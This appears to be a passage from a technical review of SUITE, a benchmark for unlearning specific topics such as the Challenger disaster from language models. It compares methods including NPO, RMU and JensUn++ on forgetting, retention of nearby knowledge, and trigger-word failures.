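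To show what a loose boundary does, they built a simpler dataset called LKF\*, modelled on LKF from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). LKF\* has direct questions about the 25 Challenger facts and retain questions only from tiers 1 to 5, so the word "Challenger" appears only in the forget data. These examples are equally consistent with forgetting just the disaster and with forgetting everything about the shuttle. With this training data, all six methods tested lowered accuracy on tier 0 from 44 percent to 16 percent or less. Even with JensUn++, the team's own method, the trained model refused to say when Challenger first flew, a question the original model had answered correctly (1983).

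The retain set therefore strongly affects what the model forgets, but what it should forget still depends on the request. If someone asks for the model to forget the disaster, losing the date of the first flight is an error, whether or not any retain example mentions that date.

On the forget side, SUITE counts a fact as remembered if any version of the question elicits it. *Unlearning That Lasts* had already shown that nine paraphrases of each RWKU question elicited far more from models than a single version did.

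SUITE reports averages for the retain side. This is a weaker test than the argument requires, because an average can hide the loss of one subject, as the MMLU average did with virology. In one run described below, gradient difference reduced the number of correct answers on Challenger's tier 0 from 11 to 2. Losing those nine answers lowers the average over 650 questions by only 1.4 points.

Scoring by the worst case can also overstate what a model remembers. Suppose a model that never learned how many people died on Challenger guesses "seven" on 5 percent of prompts. If its guesses on 32 versions of the question were independent, it would give the right number at least once with probability $1-0.95^{32}$, or 81 percent. A retrained reference would show how often this happens, but SUITE doesn't have one. Models that refuse therefore score better than models that guess as if they had never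 learned the fact. The instructions for writing the questions exclude answers that are easy to guess, such as left or right, but the published set includes a question about which booster failed, to which the answer is "right".

### What held-out questions revealed

Peleg and colleagues used LKF\* to unlearn the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B and then measured retention in two ways. One test reworded the 125 retain questions the methods had trained on. The other used 125 new questions from the same five tiers.

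Unlearning with gradient difference raised the model's score on the reworded training questions from 27.7 percent to 44.9 percent, but lowered its score on the new questions from 36.0 percent to 13.6 percent, or from 45 right answers to 17. NPO raised the score on the training questions to 76.5 percent and lowered the score on the new ones to 21 percent. Unlearning had removed much of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but a tester with only the training questions would have concluded that this knowledge had improved.

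The scores rose because the original model got almost three quarters of the retain training questions wrong, and both methods train on the correct answers, so they taught the model facts it hadn't known. RMU, JensUn++ and its predecessor JensUn try to preserve the model's original behaviour on retain data, and their scores on the reworded questions stayed between 24 and 27 percent at every setting tried. A retain score that rises during unlearning therefore suggests that the test overlaps with the training data. In TOFU, the score can't reveal this overlap by rising, because the model has already memorised the retain answers. Rehearsal can only keep the score high, which looks the same as successful retention.

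The gap also appears with SUITE's fuller training data. When Llama unlearned all four topics at once, NPO raised accuracy on the retain training questions from 44 to 94 percent, while average accuracy on the test questions fell from 53 to 51 percent. The damage was much smaller than with LKF\*, but the score on the training questions was just as misleading.

### When a single word triggers the damage

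After unlearning, a model should answer the shared-word questions as the original model did, even where the original was wrong. Peleg and colleagues put ten of these questions, all containing the word "Challenger", to the models trained on LKF\*. They then asked the same questions with "challenger" in lower case, which changes the tokens but hardly the meaning.

The RMU model produced gibberish on all ten questions with the capital letter and readable answers on all ten without it. Asked who makes the muscle car, it wrote a string of phrases about "in the year". With only the capital changed to a small c, it correctly answered Dodge, so it had evidently kept the fact.

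JensUn, which trains a model to answer forget questions with "No idea", put strings of "No" into six of the ten capitalised answers and two of the lower-case ones. After NPO, the model mentioned the disaster in two answers to unrelated questions. Gradient difference gave broken answers with either spelling, so the capital letter doesn't explain its failures. JensUn++ and PDU, which treats unlearning as constrained optimisation, gave fluent answers throughout.

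Ten questions about one word are too few to estimate how common such triggers are. The lower-case version isn't a perfect control, because it sometimes changed the original model's answer too. For example, when asked which ship gave Challenger Deep its name, the original model answered HMS Challenger with the capital and Trieste without it. Still, the contrast for RMU is too sharp to be an accident. It also agrees with the experiments in which a hazardous term among the wrong options disrupted RMU's answers to harmless exam questions.

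An ordering by subject would place a question about a Dodge car very far from one about a space disaster. If the model gets that question wrong, a test with only subject tiers would either miss the failure or count it as damage to general knowledge.

### Forgetting four topics in a row

In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B unlearned the four topics one after another, this time with SUITE's training data. The table gives percentages measured after the fourth topic, averaged over all four. The forget column is the share of facts still recoverable with at least one direct, indirect or reverse question.

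| | Forget | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 | Same form | Shared word | General knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 64.0 | 86.0 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 38.0 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 64.5 | 85.0 | 57.2 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 | 24.8 | 61.0 | 85.0 | 58.2 |
| PDU | 33.0 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 | 37.8 | 67.5 | 84.0 | 58.5 |
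| JensUn | 14.0 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 | 34.8 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 | 38.5 | 63.5 | 86.0 | 57.8 |

MMLU stayed within a point of its starting value for every method, while tier 0 lost between 12 percent (JensUn++) and 61 percent (gradient difference) of its accuracy in the same runs. Accuracy on the general-knowledge questions, which require a written answer, also hardly changed. For Llama, MMLU's multiple-choice format therefore cannot be the main reason it missed the damage, which was mostly close to the target.

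The format mattered more on a larger model. When Qwen3.5-9B went through the same sequence with PDU, its MMLU score fell from 79.8 to 78.5, but its score on written general-knowledge questions fell from 89 to 44. A judge model also found its answers to everyday instructions worse than the original model's in nearly every comparison that wasn't a tie. A tester who used only MMLU to check world knowledge would have missed the severe drop on written questions.

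Distance explains only some of the pattern in the table. Gradient difference removed 12 percent of the accuracy on tiers 1 to 10 and 18 percent on the more distant tiers 11 to 15, most likely because the method trained on other questions about the nearer subjects and on none about the farther ones. Tiers 11 to 15 are both the most distant and the only ones without training data, so SUITE cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of training.

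Sentence form mattered for NPO, which lost 36 percent of its accuracy on the same-form questions, compared with 27 percent on tiers 1 to 10 and 45 percent on tier 0. Chang and Lee found larger losses on questions of the same form than on questions about related subjects. The two results are compatible because the related subjects in Chang and Lee's test were other people, whereas tier 0 covers the shuttle or person named in the forget set. SUITE's training data also includes same-form questions, which should have reduced the effect.

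### What the finer training data changed

SUITE is a training set as well as a test, and training on it helped every method except RMU. Models unlearned using NPO and PDU with LKF\* seemed to forget well, but the full range of questions could still draw out at least 92 percent of the Challenger facts. With SUITE's training data, that figure was 12 percent for NPO and 36 percent for PDU, and retention also improved.

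Some of this gain comes from training on data that resembles the test. SUITE's forget data, unlike LKF\*'s, includes reverse questions, and its retain data covers tier 0, sentence form and shared words, all of which appear in the evaluation. The indirect questions are better evidence of real forgetting, because the training data includes only direct and reverse ones.

SUITE also pairs each retain example with a forget example in the same format, so the model can't use the format to tell which facts to drop. After unlearning with gradient difference, questions drew out 40 percent of the Challenger facts without pairing and 4 percent with it. For PDU, the figures were 72 and 36 percent. Pairing had no consistent effect on retention.

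It is less clear which kinds of retain data are needed. When Peleg and colleagues left the same-form examples out of JensUn++'s training, its retain average on the Challenger topic fell from 50.5 to 48.5. Leaving out the shared-word examples lowered the average to 49.5 but raised the score on the shared-word questions from 62 to 68 percent. The rise amounts to only three questions out of 50, but it gives no sign that the examples were protecting anything. Peleg and colleagues suggest that tier 0 already supplies enough harmless uses of "Challenger".

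On SUITE, RMU did not make the model forget the facts at any usable setting. Five of the six settings tried left at least 96 percent of the facts recoverable. The strongest setting still left 76 percent recoverable, and it reduced the MMLU score to 23.5 percent, about the level of guessing. RMU had appeared almost perfect on LKF\*, where direct questions recovered at most 4 percent of the facts, but indirect questions raised that share by 76 points.

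The capital-letter experiment suggests why. If RMU mainly learns to scramble the model's activity whenever "Challenger" appears, an indirect question that omits the word won't set off the scrambling. SUITE's retain data would also keep RMU from relying on the word, because it includes harmless questions that contain it. This explanation is an inference, and it may apply only to short questions and answers, whereas RMU was designed to remove a field of knowledge using long documents.

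### JensUn++

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse forget questions with a natural sentence such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, it keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. It measures both with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

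where $P$ and $Q$ are two distributions over the next token and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its value never exceeds $\ln 2$, so the forget loss can't grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent. The method also rescales the forget loss during training to stop either goal from dominating the other.

Its most useful addition is training the model to refuse even after it has started to answer. In half of the forget examples the refusal comes at once, and in the rest it follows the first few tokens of the real answer. Without this step, questions could still draw out 48 percent of the Challenger facts, even though the training loss was already below one millionth. Adding it reduced that share to zero.

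In the sequential test on Llama, JensUn++ forgot the most and also kept the most on tier 0, so its good retention isn't the result of weak forgetting. It was the only method that never answered forget questions with gibberish; the others did so 25 to 84 percent of the time. But it still refused some questions it should have answered, such as which friend went to India with Steve Jobs in 1974, which the original model had answered correctly. Its tier 0 score for Jobs was 52 percent both before and after unlearning, so it presumably got another question right that the original model had missed.

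Results on other models are more mixed. When Ministral-3-3B unlearned all four topics together, JensUn++ left none of the forgotten facts recoverable, but the tier 0 score fell from 38.7 to 22.7 percent. JensUn, NPO and PDU preserved more of tier 0 but unlearned less. The average over all retain questions fell by less than 2 points, which hides the loss in tier 0.

Some of the forgotten knowledge also remained in the model. Peleg and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on the retain data, which contains none of the forgotten facts. The share of accessible facts rose from 0 to 23 percent on Ministral and from 8 to 11 percent on Llama. In one experiment by Yoon, Hong and colleagues, text in the same form as the forgotten text restored almost all of the lost knowledge within about 24 training steps, while text in the same form as the test questions restored much less. If the same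 is true here, training on SUITE's retain data is a demanding test, because that data includes 75 questions per topic that copy the form of the forget questions.

### Small tiers of unequal difficulty

Each of the sixteen tiers has only 25 test questions per topic, so at 33 percent accuracy the margin of error for one tier on one topic is about 18 points. Peleg and colleagues therefore report tiers 1 to 10 and tiers 11 to 15 as two averages, which, with tier 0, leaves three points on the scale. The tier 0 scores in the table come from 75 questions, because Salem has no questions at that tier. Gradient difference went from 33 right answers to 13, a drop that chance can't explain. JensUn++ went from 33 to 29. Even if it lost four right answers and gained none, chance would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight.

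The tiers also differ in difficulty. On the Challenger topic, the original Llama answered 44 percent of tier 0 correctly, 33 percent of tiers 1 to 10, 65 percent of tiers 11 to 15 and 86 percent of the general-knowledge questions. A drop of 10 points would remove almost a third of the correct answers in tiers 1 to 10, but only about an eighth of those on general knowledge. Weakly learned facts may also be easier to dislodge than famous ones, which would make the distant tiers look safer than their distance alone would make them. A tester could reduce both problems by scoring only the questions that the original model answered correctly, and by comparing tiers on facts it had learned equally well.

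A language model that wasn't among those tested ranked the subjects by closeness, and people then corrected the order. Some of the placements are hard to defend. For the Challenger disaster, the Chernobyl accident is in tier 3 and the Apollo 11 mission in tier 14, while the International Space Station, which shuttles helped to build, is the most distant subject. For the Salem trials, the Terror of the French Revolution is ranked closer than the role of women in seventeenth-century Massachusetts. The instructions for writing same-form questions also use a question about Apollo 11 as an example of an unrelated fact, so the kinds of closeness aren't fully separate.

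Peleg and colleagues recommend finding the related subjects with the model that will undergo unlearning. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues apply the same idea to the forget set, prompting the target model rather than an outside generator for the material to remove.

The choice of topics and settings also limits how far the rankings generalize. All four topics are well-known American events or people, so SUITE doesn't test hazardous science, copyrighted books or private individuals. Peleg and colleagues also used some test questions to choose the settings, as can happen with TOFU's tiers. They tuned each method on the Challenger topic, including its retain test, and then counted that topic among the four in the final comparison.
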